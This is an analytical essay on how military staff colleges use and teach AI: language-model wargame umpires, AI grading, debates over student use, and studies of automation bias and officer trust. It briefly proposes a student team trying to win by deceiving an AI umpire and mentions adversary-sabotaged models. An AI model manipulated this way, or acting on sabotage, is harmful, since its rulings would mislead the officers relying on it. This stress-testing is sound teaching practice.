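The Air Corps Tactical School, at Maxwell Field in Alabama from 1931, taught most of the men who would run the American bombing campaign. Its instructors came to believe that heavily armed bombers, flying high and in tight formation by daylight, could reach a country's vital factories without fighter escort. But in an exercise at Fort Knox in 1933, fighters working with a network of ground observers repeatedly intercepted bombers. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, argued for years that fighters could stop bombers, but he failed to change the school's doctrine and left the service in 1937. Four former instructors later wrote the air plan for the war against Germany. On 17 August 1943 the Eighth Air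 Force sent 376 bombers to Schweinfurt and Regensburg and lost 60. On 14 October it sent 291 to Schweinfurt again and lost another 60, about one in five. It then stopped deep raids without escort until long-range fighters arrived in large numbers early in 1944.

Both schools had clever teachers and a new technology, but at Newport a game could show that a favoured idea was wrong. Students played the Japanese side and tried to win, and the games repeatedly showed that an American fleet that rushed across the Pacific would arrive battered and far from any repair yard. This counted against the Navy's preferred plan, and in the 1930s planners moved towards a slower advance from island to island. Reeves and others could also take results from the games to the fleet and bring the fleet's results back. Maxwell relied mostly on lectures and on map problems with an approved answer. No student there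 commanded an enemy air force with a free hand to stop the bombers, and the school kept its theory even when an exercise contradicted it.

The comparison is imperfect because the Navy had carriers to test from 1922, while the Air Corps had no B-17 until the mid-1930s and had formed much of its theory before radar made interception far easier. Still, it suggests what to look for in a game about AI, starting with whether anyone is trying to make the AI fail.

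### Language models as umpires

Umpires are scarce and slow, so colleges have started to use language models for part of the work. The best-documented trial took place at the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth on 12 November 2025. Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, who also wrote the college's AI elective, ran it with a team of students and reported it in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. They built an AI agent on Vantage, an Army data platform, and gave it the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile hit probabilities. The 32 students, in two groups of 16, had two hours of instruction on writing prompts and overriding the agent.

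In each turn the students entered their moves in a fixed-format spreadsheet. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what had happened, with losses, fuel levels and new intelligence. The officers took 60 to 90 seconds to check it, then asked follow-up questions and corrected what looked wrong. A turn took 15 to 25 minutes. The students finished nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished at most two in the same time. DVIDS says two turns is usual for a whole exercise day and calls the result a fivefold increase. The gain may be smaller, because the organisers count nine turns across both groups, or four to five each.

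More turns are useful because students learn from deciding and then seeing the result. For teaching, the game still had only nine turns, although the organisers reckon these amounted to 900 because the agent ran many random variations inside each one. Rolling the dice a hundred times on one decision gives a better estimate of the odds, but the student has still made only one decision.

The trial did not measure what the students learned. Senior observers compared the final plans to the work of an experienced headquarters, but the officers and the agent produced those plans together. In the sixth turn the agent spotted a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed. That is useful on a real staff, but at a school it matters more whether the planners would spot the next shortage themselves, and nobody tested them without the agent afterwards. The people who built the tool also judged it.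 The organisers report that groups with AI identified 40 percent more risks and alternatives, but they do not explain how they counted them or how many came from the agent.

The students' corrections to the model are the most promising part. When it underestimated how many missiles would arrive together, the students raised the enemy's lethality, which took both knowledge of missiles and the confidence to overrule a fluent answer. Earlier versions of the game had unacceptably favoured the American side.

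The same bias appeared in another Leavenworth experiment, which an instructor and two students describe in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*. The model favoured friendly forces when they told it every friendly action in detail, but its rulings looked more realistic when they gave it only the main effort and key tasks. In one turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down a defending force of more than five. The model left the battalion at 75 percent strength and cut the enemy to 40 percent, which the staff found far too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, they found that it had assumed fully effective air and artillery support, as its data allowed, while they had assumed without saying so that the support would do little. With both kinds of support marked as marginal, the battalion fell to 55 percent.

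This is close to how an AI-assisted game should teach. The officers disagreed with a ruling, asked why, and found an assumption they hadn't known they were making. The authors also conclude that the test proved the model's logic sound, but the reruns showed only that its numbers move in a sensible direction when support weakens. Rerunning the model can't show whether a battalion in that position would really keep three quarters of its strength in combat.

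Maxwell's weakness could return in these games in a new form. The Leavenworth designers fill the umpire's library with doctrine and see this as protection against bias, but an umpire that judges plans by current doctrine will tend to reward plans that follow it. At the Army War College, instructors let a model choose the criteria for comparing the two sides' plans in Pacific Strategy. It chose the balance of risk and decisiveness, the integration of different kinds of forces, and work with allies, which, War Room notes, generally mirror the curriculum. A student with an unusual but good idea might therefore lose to one who followed the curriculum. The faculty decided the outcomes of large battles themselves and used the model for loss estimates and reports, which still needed editing because it sometimes made things up.

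Compton and colleagues also object that players are more likely to accept a ruling without question when it comes from a model, and that some start playing to beat the machine instead of the enemy. When a human umpire rules that a carrier has sunk, players can argue, and the umpire has to give reasons. The Leavenworth students did question their model, so uncritical acceptance isn't inevitable, but they were taking part in an experiment about questioning it.

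### The Naval War College and "SI"

Newport has since tried the technology on a far larger scale. Its Global 21 game for the Pacific Fleet involved more than 700 people and ran 20 hours a day for nine days. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe a physics-based simulation that calculated which ships could find and track some of the others. They also describe "SI tools", including the Air Force Wargaming Institute's MAGE, that searched the game's records for findings.

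SI stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Some agencies still write AI. A college's use of the term SI doesn't indicate how good its software is, so the name is unhelpful for tools that students are supposed to check.

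The SI tools at Global 21 described the game well but analysed it unreliably. They could report that a ship had been lost but miss that the loss would matter three turns later. This was partly because different umpires recorded the same ship by its hull number, its name or a three-letter code. The simulation improved the rulings on which ships had detected which, but it needed computers, secure rooms and people who understood both the software and the tactics. It also required exact courses and speeds, although the game was meant for commanders thinking about a whole campaign.

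Global 21 was run for the fleet's planners, not as a class, so it offers no evidence about learning. It would also be hard for a college to reproduce, because a seminar with two instructors can't assemble such a team, and an instructor with a chatbot subscription has no way to check the physics. At the Army War College, the government's tool kept freezing, so groups moved to commercial models, often on instructors' personal accounts. The material was unclassified, but War Room raises the concern that it could reveal how American officers think.

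### The dispute over student work

Games fill only part of a ten-month course. For the rest, students mainly read, write and discuss, and language models can now do much of the reading and writing for them.

James Lacey, who teaches at Marine Corps University, thinks that colleges should stop resisting AI. In *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (Lacey, 2025), he announced that he would no longer assess writing. Students would write with AI and hand in their prompts so that he could follow their thinking. He planned to halve his seminars to seven or eight people, so that everyone would have to take part, and to have students teach themselves beforehand with chatbots, study guides and AI-made podcasts based on the readings. One student had already given Lacey's published work to an AI and asked it to predict the oral examination questions. Its list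 included all four questions that Lacey asked.

Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University, replied that Lacey can use AI well because he spent decades learning without it. In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025) wants students to form their own judgement first, much as children learn arithmetic before they get calculators. He also wants them to pass regular checkpoints without AI. At the Army War College, he saw students challenge their classmates readily but defer to a chatbot because its balanced tone made it sound neutral. He also worries about models that an adversary has sabotaged.

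In *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Lacey replied that Woessner was treating war college students, who are about 40, like schoolchildren. He argued that they can already read and write, that they know AI makes things up, and that limiting their use of it will soon amount to "professional malpractice". He proposed that AI systems teach the basics for two hours a day, leaving the rest of the day for wargames and research. As evidence, he quoted his students, one of whom called AI a "cognitive multiplier", and cited a Harvard study in which physics students with an AI tutor learned twice as much in half the time. In *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education* (2026), Woessner still insisted that the technology must not supplant progress in reading, writing and critical thinking.

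Lacey is right that a ban would fail and that majors don't need help with grammar. His argument from age is weaker, because a 40-year-old who has never planned a campaign is a beginner at it. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, borrow three terms from medicine. "Never-skilling" is handing a task to AI before learning to do it, "mis-skilling" is picking up the AI's errors, and "de-skilling" is losing an ability one once had. Experience protects against never-skilling at most.

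Studies outside the military also suggest that using AI can leave people less able to work without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse in a later examination taken without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers largely removed the harm. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a growth fell from 28 percent before its introduction to 22 percent afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may explain part of the fall. But the doctors were mid-career specialists, a group Lacey expects to be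 safe from such a loss of skill.

The Harvard result is real, though Lacey overstates it. Students with the tutor learned about twice as much as those in class, but in about 49 minutes against 60, and the researchers tested them straight after the lesson, so the study can't show how much they retained. The tutor's designers had also told it to lead students through each step without giving away the solution. Together the studies suggest that the effect depends on whether the student or the AI does the thinking. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they won't stop students from leaving the thinking to the AI, and may make it more tempting.

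None of these people was planning a campaign, and student testimonials can't supply the missing evidence, because people judge their own learning poorly. *Editorial Introduction* (Combes, 2025), written from the Baltic Defence College, lists open questions, including how to measure whether AI improves military education.

### AI that grades

Instructors are also handing work to AI. Lacey gave an AI a few sentences on how he grades and had it grade 30 old papers. It gave every paper the same grade he had. Joyce ran a larger test at Leavenworth with Athena, a grading assistant the college had built, and reported it in *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Athena graded 50 examinations that faculty had already marked, and 42 of its grades (84 percent) were within five percentage points of the faculty grade. The average gap was 2.6 points, with a standard deviation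 of 3.7.

These figures measure agreement with one human marker, who may have been wrong. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how widely the faculty's grades varied. If most officers scored between 82 and 92, a program that gave everyone 87 would come within five points most of the time. If the faculty's grades had a standard deviation of about 3.7, Athena's gaps would be no more consistent than that program's. Joyce doesn't report the spread, or how closely two instructors agree on the same paper. Athena was clearly useful in another way, since it found contradictory directions in the college's rubrics and questions, which students had been complaining about.

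Joyce compares the "grade chain" to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In both, an AI applies criteria to a case and makes a recommendation, and a person decides. He argues that instructors who question hundreds of recommended grades would practise the habits that commanders need, in a setting where mistakes do much less harm. To show uncertainty, he had Athena imitate 50 graders, some strict, some lenient and some devoted to doctrine, and then did the same with a second language model. The aim was to let instructors ask why a minority disagreed.

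The comparison is a good argument for testing AI in schools before relying on it in combat. The panel of imitation graders is less convincing. Athena's lenient graders gave higher marks because Joyce had told them to be lenient, so the graders' disagreement largely reflects their instructions. It could be wide on an easy paper or narrow on one that both models misread, and a commander who treated it as a measure of doubt would be badly misled. The wrong people also get the practice, because the instructors do the questioning and the students only receive the grade. Students could instead mark an AI's assessment of an anonymous plan and defend every change they make.

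### Where to allow, require and bar AI

A course designer could start with face-to-face conversation with students, which Lacey and Woessner both rely on. An oral examination works only if the student can't consult an AI during it. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that four commercial models passed mock versions of that college's oral examination early in 2026 without seeing its core course materials. Examiners also need to ask follow-up questions, since a student can memorise answers to four questions that an AI predicted. Prompt logs are weaker evidence than they look, because a second AI can write thoughtful prompts.

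| Rule | Suitable work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barred | A first campaign plan, oral examinations, some turns of every game | Shows what the officer can do alone |
| Required | Finding planted errors in an AI's plan, overruling an AI umpire and explaining why | Gives practice in checking |
| Allowed | Finding sources, translation, slides, hints while studying | Saves time on skills the course isn't teaching |

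The same task can move between rows during the year. A major might write the first supply estimate by hand, check an AI's estimate in the winter and use AI freely by spring. This sequence follows advice in *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026), where a sergeant major who took the Army War College's short AI course says soldiers need to know how to do a task before they bring AI into it. Officers also need to be able to work without AI because, according to an article in War on the Rocks, jamming may take the tools away just when they are needed most. An instructor can easily rehearse this by switching the AI off without notice halfway through a game.

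Working by hand takes time, so a college that wants students to practise both by hand and with AI will have to cover fewer topics or play fewer turns. It can save some of that time by using a model to help umpire. The model can update the map, track fuel and draft reports, while people rule on the decisive battles. Another team of students can try to win by deceiving the AI. The college should also record each time a plan that followed doctrine lost, and send the list to a unit that can test those cases in the field.

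Colleges will find it harder to avoid deciding whether students may use AI once a standard wargame or examination counts heavily towards class standing, as Hegseth's November memorandum requires. If every student has AI throughout a graded game, the mark will partly measure the software. If nobody has it, the game will test a way of working that many staffs have already abandoned. A college could allow AI in only one half of the game, grade the halves separately and report both marks.

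## Training officers to rely on AI neither too much nor too little

An officer who uses AI for half of a wargame may fall into automation bias (accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong) or algorithm aversion (rejecting it when it is right). Avoiding both means trusting a system as much as its tested accuracy warrants, which researchers call calibrated reliance.

| | Officer accepts the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
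|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both killed people. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner although data from their Aegis system pointed to a civilian flight. Excessive trust gets more attention. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An officer who ignores a correct warning may therefore escape the criticism that an officer who acts on a false warning would face.

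Good training sometimes teaches people to leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. Planning staffs may face something similar. An article in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, *Защо ВВС на САЩ се обръщат към изкуствен интелект*, describes a US Air Force test called DASH-3, in which military teams and AI tools planned air strikes and other operations. The best tool's plans were workable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the human teams. The teams took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one. Comparing the best tool with all the human teams overstates the machines' advantage, but a staff that rejected such plans out of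 habit would still lose a lot.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI in future officers. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken part in a nine-country survey in 2022, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

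Both groups learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape, and practised on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback. Then they identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most first answers they received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the AI was right about half the time, whatever participants had read about its testing.

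The researchers counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 percent. Members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 percent. The groups had almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, at 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public.

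These figures are shares of all qualifying trials, including those in which the AI was right and an automation-bias error was impossible, so they understate how often people accept a wrong recommendation. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the predicted acceptance rates are 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the cadets still accepted about one in twelve wrong recommendations on a task they could check by eye.

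People can do much worse than the cadets did. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, cites research at the Wharton business school in which users followed an AI assistant about three quarters of the time when it was wrong. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would. The tasks were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap may be because every cadet had to answer before seeing the AI's answer. A targeting display will often show the recommendation first.

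### How the mistakes add up

The number of mistakes a headquarters makes also depends on how often its system is wrong and how often its officers reject correct recommendations. The table uses the West Point model's rates for accepting wrong recommendations and, only as an illustration, a 5 percent rate for rejecting correct ones.

| How often the system is right | Wrong recommendations accepted, per 1,000 recommendations (cadets' rate) | The same at the public's rate | Right recommendations rejected, per 1,000 recommendations |
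|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 17 | 36 | 40 |
| 95 percent | 4 | 9 | 48 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 2 | 50 |

As the system improves, rejecting good advice becomes by far the more common mistake. It may still be the less serious one. Suppose a commander judges that hitting a civilian bus would be 99 times as bad as letting a missile launcher escape. The commander should then accept a recommendation to strike only if it is more than 99 percent likely to be right. In general, an officer should accept when

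p > H / (H + M)

where p is the probability that the recommendation is right, H is the harm from accepting a wrong one and M is the harm from rejecting a right one. For a suggested change to a memo, the two harms are about equal and the threshold falls to 50 percent. Nobody can measure such harms exactly, and the law forbids some strikes whatever the sum says. But the rule does show why it makes little sense to ask how far officers should trust AI in general. The same major should be easy to persuade about a memo and hard to persuade about a target.

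The table probably overrates the best system, because people's habits change with the machine they use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who use a system that is right 99 percent of the time will rarely see it fail, and some will stop checking for errors.

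### Did education make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' results to their training. West Point teaches every cadet something about working with AI, and it made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Horowitz told Defense One that training against automation bias "could be effective", but conceded that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces. The paper's authors are more cautious, saying that training appears to help but that they can't prove it.

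West Point selects its students, so the cadets were not a randomly assigned group, and nobody tested them before they arrived. They all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public sample, and 59 percent had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the public sample.

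The surveys were also three years apart. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but the second is harder to accept, because ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and many people had caught a chatbot making something up by May 2025. American students surveyed in the same month would have been a better comparison.

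The biggest problem may be that the cadets were much better at the task before anyone advised them. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, about what they would get by guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an AI, and gains if it does better than chance. But if friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common and the person and adviser make mistakes independently, someone who is right 77 percent of the time should follow contrary advice only from an adviser who is right more often than that. The cadets may therefore have resisted bad advice because they could recognise aircraft, regardless of what they had learned about AI.

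The gap between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But the practice had only five pictures, and a person who guesses will get three or more right half the time, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference in ability.

The same model gives a more direct reason to doubt that lessons about AI were responsible. It included an index of each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Cadets scored much higher than the public, but within each group a higher score did not predict fewer mistakes. If knowing about AI had protected the cadets, the better-informed ones should have done better, unless the relationship is too uneven for a simple model to detect. General military habits, such as identifying a target before shooting at it, or the academy's selection of students could explain the result equally well.

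The apparent tie on algorithm aversion is also doubtful. The researchers counted people as averse if the AI was right and they did not switch answers. The AI should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or some 258, so the 229 cases of "aversion" would be nearly nine in ten of those. Cadets are very unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. Most had probably already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had no reason to switch. The number of trials supports this explanation, because 516 is close to the total expected if the researchers had kept every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer.

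A rough correction assumes that people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice. On that assumption, cadets rejected about half of the correct recommendations that contradicted them, and the public rejected about four fifths. The time limit probably lowered everyone's accuracy, and different results in a few trials would change these estimates considerably. Still, the cadets may have been better than the public at both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that people who didn't switch may simply have been confident in their first answer.

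Cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they read about the AI's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text. Heeding test results is a good instinct in a real force, but in the experiment the "tested" AI was wrong as often as the untested one. Cadets had no way of knowing that, and an officer who reads a manufacturer's brochure may be in the same position.

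### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn's original study suggests that more AI knowledge does not always improve judgement, so some courses may not help. They gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and compared how often people changed their answers after AI advice. People with the least AI background switched 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

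The researchers explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Complete beginners are wary of AI. People who have read some news and used some applications feel they understand it but don't yet know how it fails. Those with the most background know what it can do and when to check it. Familiarity produced the largest swing, with the chance of switching rising from 19 percent among people who had barely heard of AI to a peak of 29 percent, then falling to 22 percent among those most familiar with it.

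A short staff college course with an impressive demonstration could lead a major who was wary of AI to rely on it too much.

The evidence for the curve is only suggestive. The study compared different people at one moment and taught them nothing, so it cannot show whether an individual who takes a course would follow the same curve. Switching is also not an error in itself, because half the advice was right. Finally, the estimate for the most knowledgeable people depends on very few respondents, since only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

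The study found a more consistent pattern for skill at the task. People who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people who got them all right. Those with perfect scores also followed the well-tested AI more often than the untested one, about 20 percent of the time versus 16 percent. Together with the West Point results, this suggests that officers should become good at identifying vehicles before they use AI to do it. This fits Woessner's argument for learning without AI first, though he was concerned with writing and reasoning.

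### What officers say and what they do

Cadets in their early twenties won't approve strikes for many years, and most of the evidence about officers who already do concerns their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to an earlier account, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI system in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision, its autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and the rules governing it. The officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

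Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. It made no difference whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology.

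The results are evidence against the idea that senior officers will trust any machine that promises victory, but they are less useful for measuring calibrated reliance. Lushenko defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably. A regulation doesn't make a classifier more accurate, though, so the officers seem to have been rating whether they approved of a system as well as whether it would work. One officer accepted that AI was a big part of the future but wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this statement expresses algorithm aversion. A questionnaire can't show whether the same officer would reject a good recommendation when tired and facing 40 more, and Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a real crisis.

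Officers may also approve systems they don't trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) describes another survey at the two colleges that month, in which officers read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine supervision. They supported battlefield AI under machine supervision more than they trusted it. Officers with more education were less trusting. In a later podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko attributes such attitudes to culture, saying that senior officers have absorbed the message from above that AI will change war and that the force needs it to stay ahead. A course that makes such officers more sceptical may not change what they approve, because they already approve systems they don't trust.

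In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares officers at civilian universities. These younger participants were more willing than the war college officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), a study by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Kahn and colleagues interpret this line of research as showing that participants trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its use and oversight.

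The Reserve Officers' Training Corps and West Point surveys involved different students and asked different things, so they don't settle whether young officers are too trusting of AI or properly sceptical. Both results could be true of the same person. A cadet could say that an imperfect system is worth having and still refuse its advice when a wing has the wrong shape. In the podcast, Sparrow warns against deferring to "digital natives", because people who grew up with a technology may be used to it without understanding it. Adam Henschke, another philosopher, adds that whether a person trusts a system is separate from whether the system deserves that trust. Training has to make officers' trust match what the system deserves, and a survey of attitudes measures only their trust.

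### What the training should contain

Officers need practice with AI systems that make mistakes, and ordinary use provides little of it. If a system is right 98 percent of the time, an officer who sees 50 recommendations has a 36 percent chance of seeing no mistakes at all. An instructor can plant ten mistakes in an afternoon, but students who have watched an AI fail that often may go back to their units and ignore a good one. The instructor should therefore tell them how often the real system fails, and finish with a session in which errors are as rare as they are in service. Some of the correct recommendations should look odd, so that students who reject whatever surprises them also lose marks.

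Exercises should also include cases where the AI misses something. In the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, Army research psychologist Michael Hay distinguishes between errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no cue. The West Point experiment could measure only the first kind. An exercise can test for the second by hiding a launcher that the AI doesn't flag and checking whether anyone is still watching the video. Hay also wants leaders to practise with AI that is slow, unavailable or under enemy manipulation, and wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres on how tired, overloaded units rely on it. The West Point cadets were under little strain during their 12-minute survey, so their error rates may be a poor guide to those of exhausted headquarters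 staff.

Students should also work through a numerical example of what a stated accuracy means. An officer learns almost nothing from "extensively tested", and even "95 percent accurate" can mislead. Suppose a system scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It correctly flags 19 of the launchers, but it also flags 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49 vehicles. The system is 95 percent accurate because it classified 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. Yet only 19 of the 68 vehicles on the target list are launchers, which gives it a precision of 28 percent. One officer in Lushenko's experiment confused the two measures, asking for "precision above 95 percent accuracy" in strike systems without a human to hold accountable. If a staff college taught only one calculation about AI, this would be a good choice, because the same software will produce a list with a larger share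 of false alarms in places where launchers are rarer.

The last habit is to check before accepting. The West Point procedure is a reasonable model. The officer looks at the evidence, commits to an answer, and then sees what the AI recommends. If the two agree, the officer can usually move on. If they disagree, the officer should name a specific feature that would settle the matter and look for it, preferably in a source the AI did not use, because rechecking an old photograph won't show that a building has since changed hands. Asking the system for an explanation is a weaker check. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

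Staffs can't check every recommendation, or they would lose the time that the AI saves. They could match their checks to the harm a mistake would do, reviewing every proposed strike but only a sample of memos. They also need to keep discussing decisions with each other. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper ones, and discussed their decisions less beforehand. An instructor can counter this by having two students write down their answers separately and defend them to each other before either sees the AI's recommendation.

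## Teaching legal and ethical restraint and the duty to object

An officer who checks a recommendation and finds it doubtful must still act on that doubt, perhaps in front of a commander who wants to strike. Armed forces teach the law of war partly so that officers will show restraint in such situations. Few researchers have tested whether this teaching works when restraint has a serious downside, and none of the main studies involved AI.

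### Cadets and the combatant's trilemma

The political scientist Andrew Bell built his surveys of American officer trainees around what he calls the combatant's trilemma: an officer can usually have only two of military advantage, the safety of the troops and the safety of civilians. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* illustrates it with an enemy outpost next to a civilian family's house. An air strike destroys the outpost and keeps the soldiers safe, but may kill the family. Sending soldiers in on foot spares the family but puts the soldiers at risk. If the unit does nothing, the soldiers and the family stay safe, but the enemy keeps the outpost.

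In *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), Andrew Bell surveyed 1,126 trainees at the beginning or end of three programmes: West Point, the part-time Reserve Officers' Training Corps and the three-month Officer Candidate School. All three teach the same rules, but West Point spends more hours on them. Bell asked whether trainees would risk members of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. Beginners in every programme were ambivalent or put their own troops first. West Point cadets near graduation put civilians first, while answers in the other two programmes hardly changed. The lighter training did make trainees more protective of civilians when this put only the mission at risk. Civilian students showed no change during university, so growing older doesn't explain the shift.

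A modest amount of teaching therefore seems to help when restraint means sacrificing a mission, but much more seems to be needed when restraint may lead to a friend's death. However, Bell compared beginners with older cadets rather than following the same people over time. West Point cadets also live in a military environment for four years, so the effect of the law lessons is hard to separate from everything else. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) found that Democratic-leaning cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps generally gave civilian protection more weight than Republican-leaning ones, and part of the gap remained after training.

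Bell also asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers, although they were no stricter about other rules. They also seemed to put more emphasis on ethics and protecting civilians, but those differences were not statistically significant. Units whose leaders described protecting civilians as the right thing to do gave it much higher priority, even after Bell adjusted for enemy threat, morale and time under fire. This is closer to evidence about conduct, but the same veteran rated both the leader and the unit from memory, and someone proud of the unit would probably rate both highly.

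### Ethics training in Iraq

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied ethics training given to soldiers at war. In late 2007 the general commanding an American division in Iraq ordered the training for everyone in the division. Leaders showed their immediate subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them for 60 to 90 minutes in all. The subordinates then taught their own soldiers, and so on down the ranks. The researchers compared random samples from one brigade of about 3,500, surveying 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it.

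| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Insulted or cursed at civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |

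All of these changes were statistically significant except the one for hitting and kicking. They are large for such a short course, but more than a third of the trained soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

The study had no untrained brigade for comparison. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow individuals, and the soldiers had recently heard from their own leaders which answers were right. A bigger problem may be that the brigade saw less combat in the later period, since combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. About 50 percent of the first sample had been attacked or ambushed after three or four months in Iraq, compared with 51 percent of the second sample, which had been there for most of a year. If both groups were counting from the start of the deployment, as the survey's wording suggests,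 the later months were probably much quieter. Warner and colleagues point out that soldiers across Iraq generally behaved worse the longer they stayed. That is a good argument against the idea that soldiers simply improve with time, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that this brigade behaved better because it had a few quiet months.

### Lawyers, comrades and sergeants

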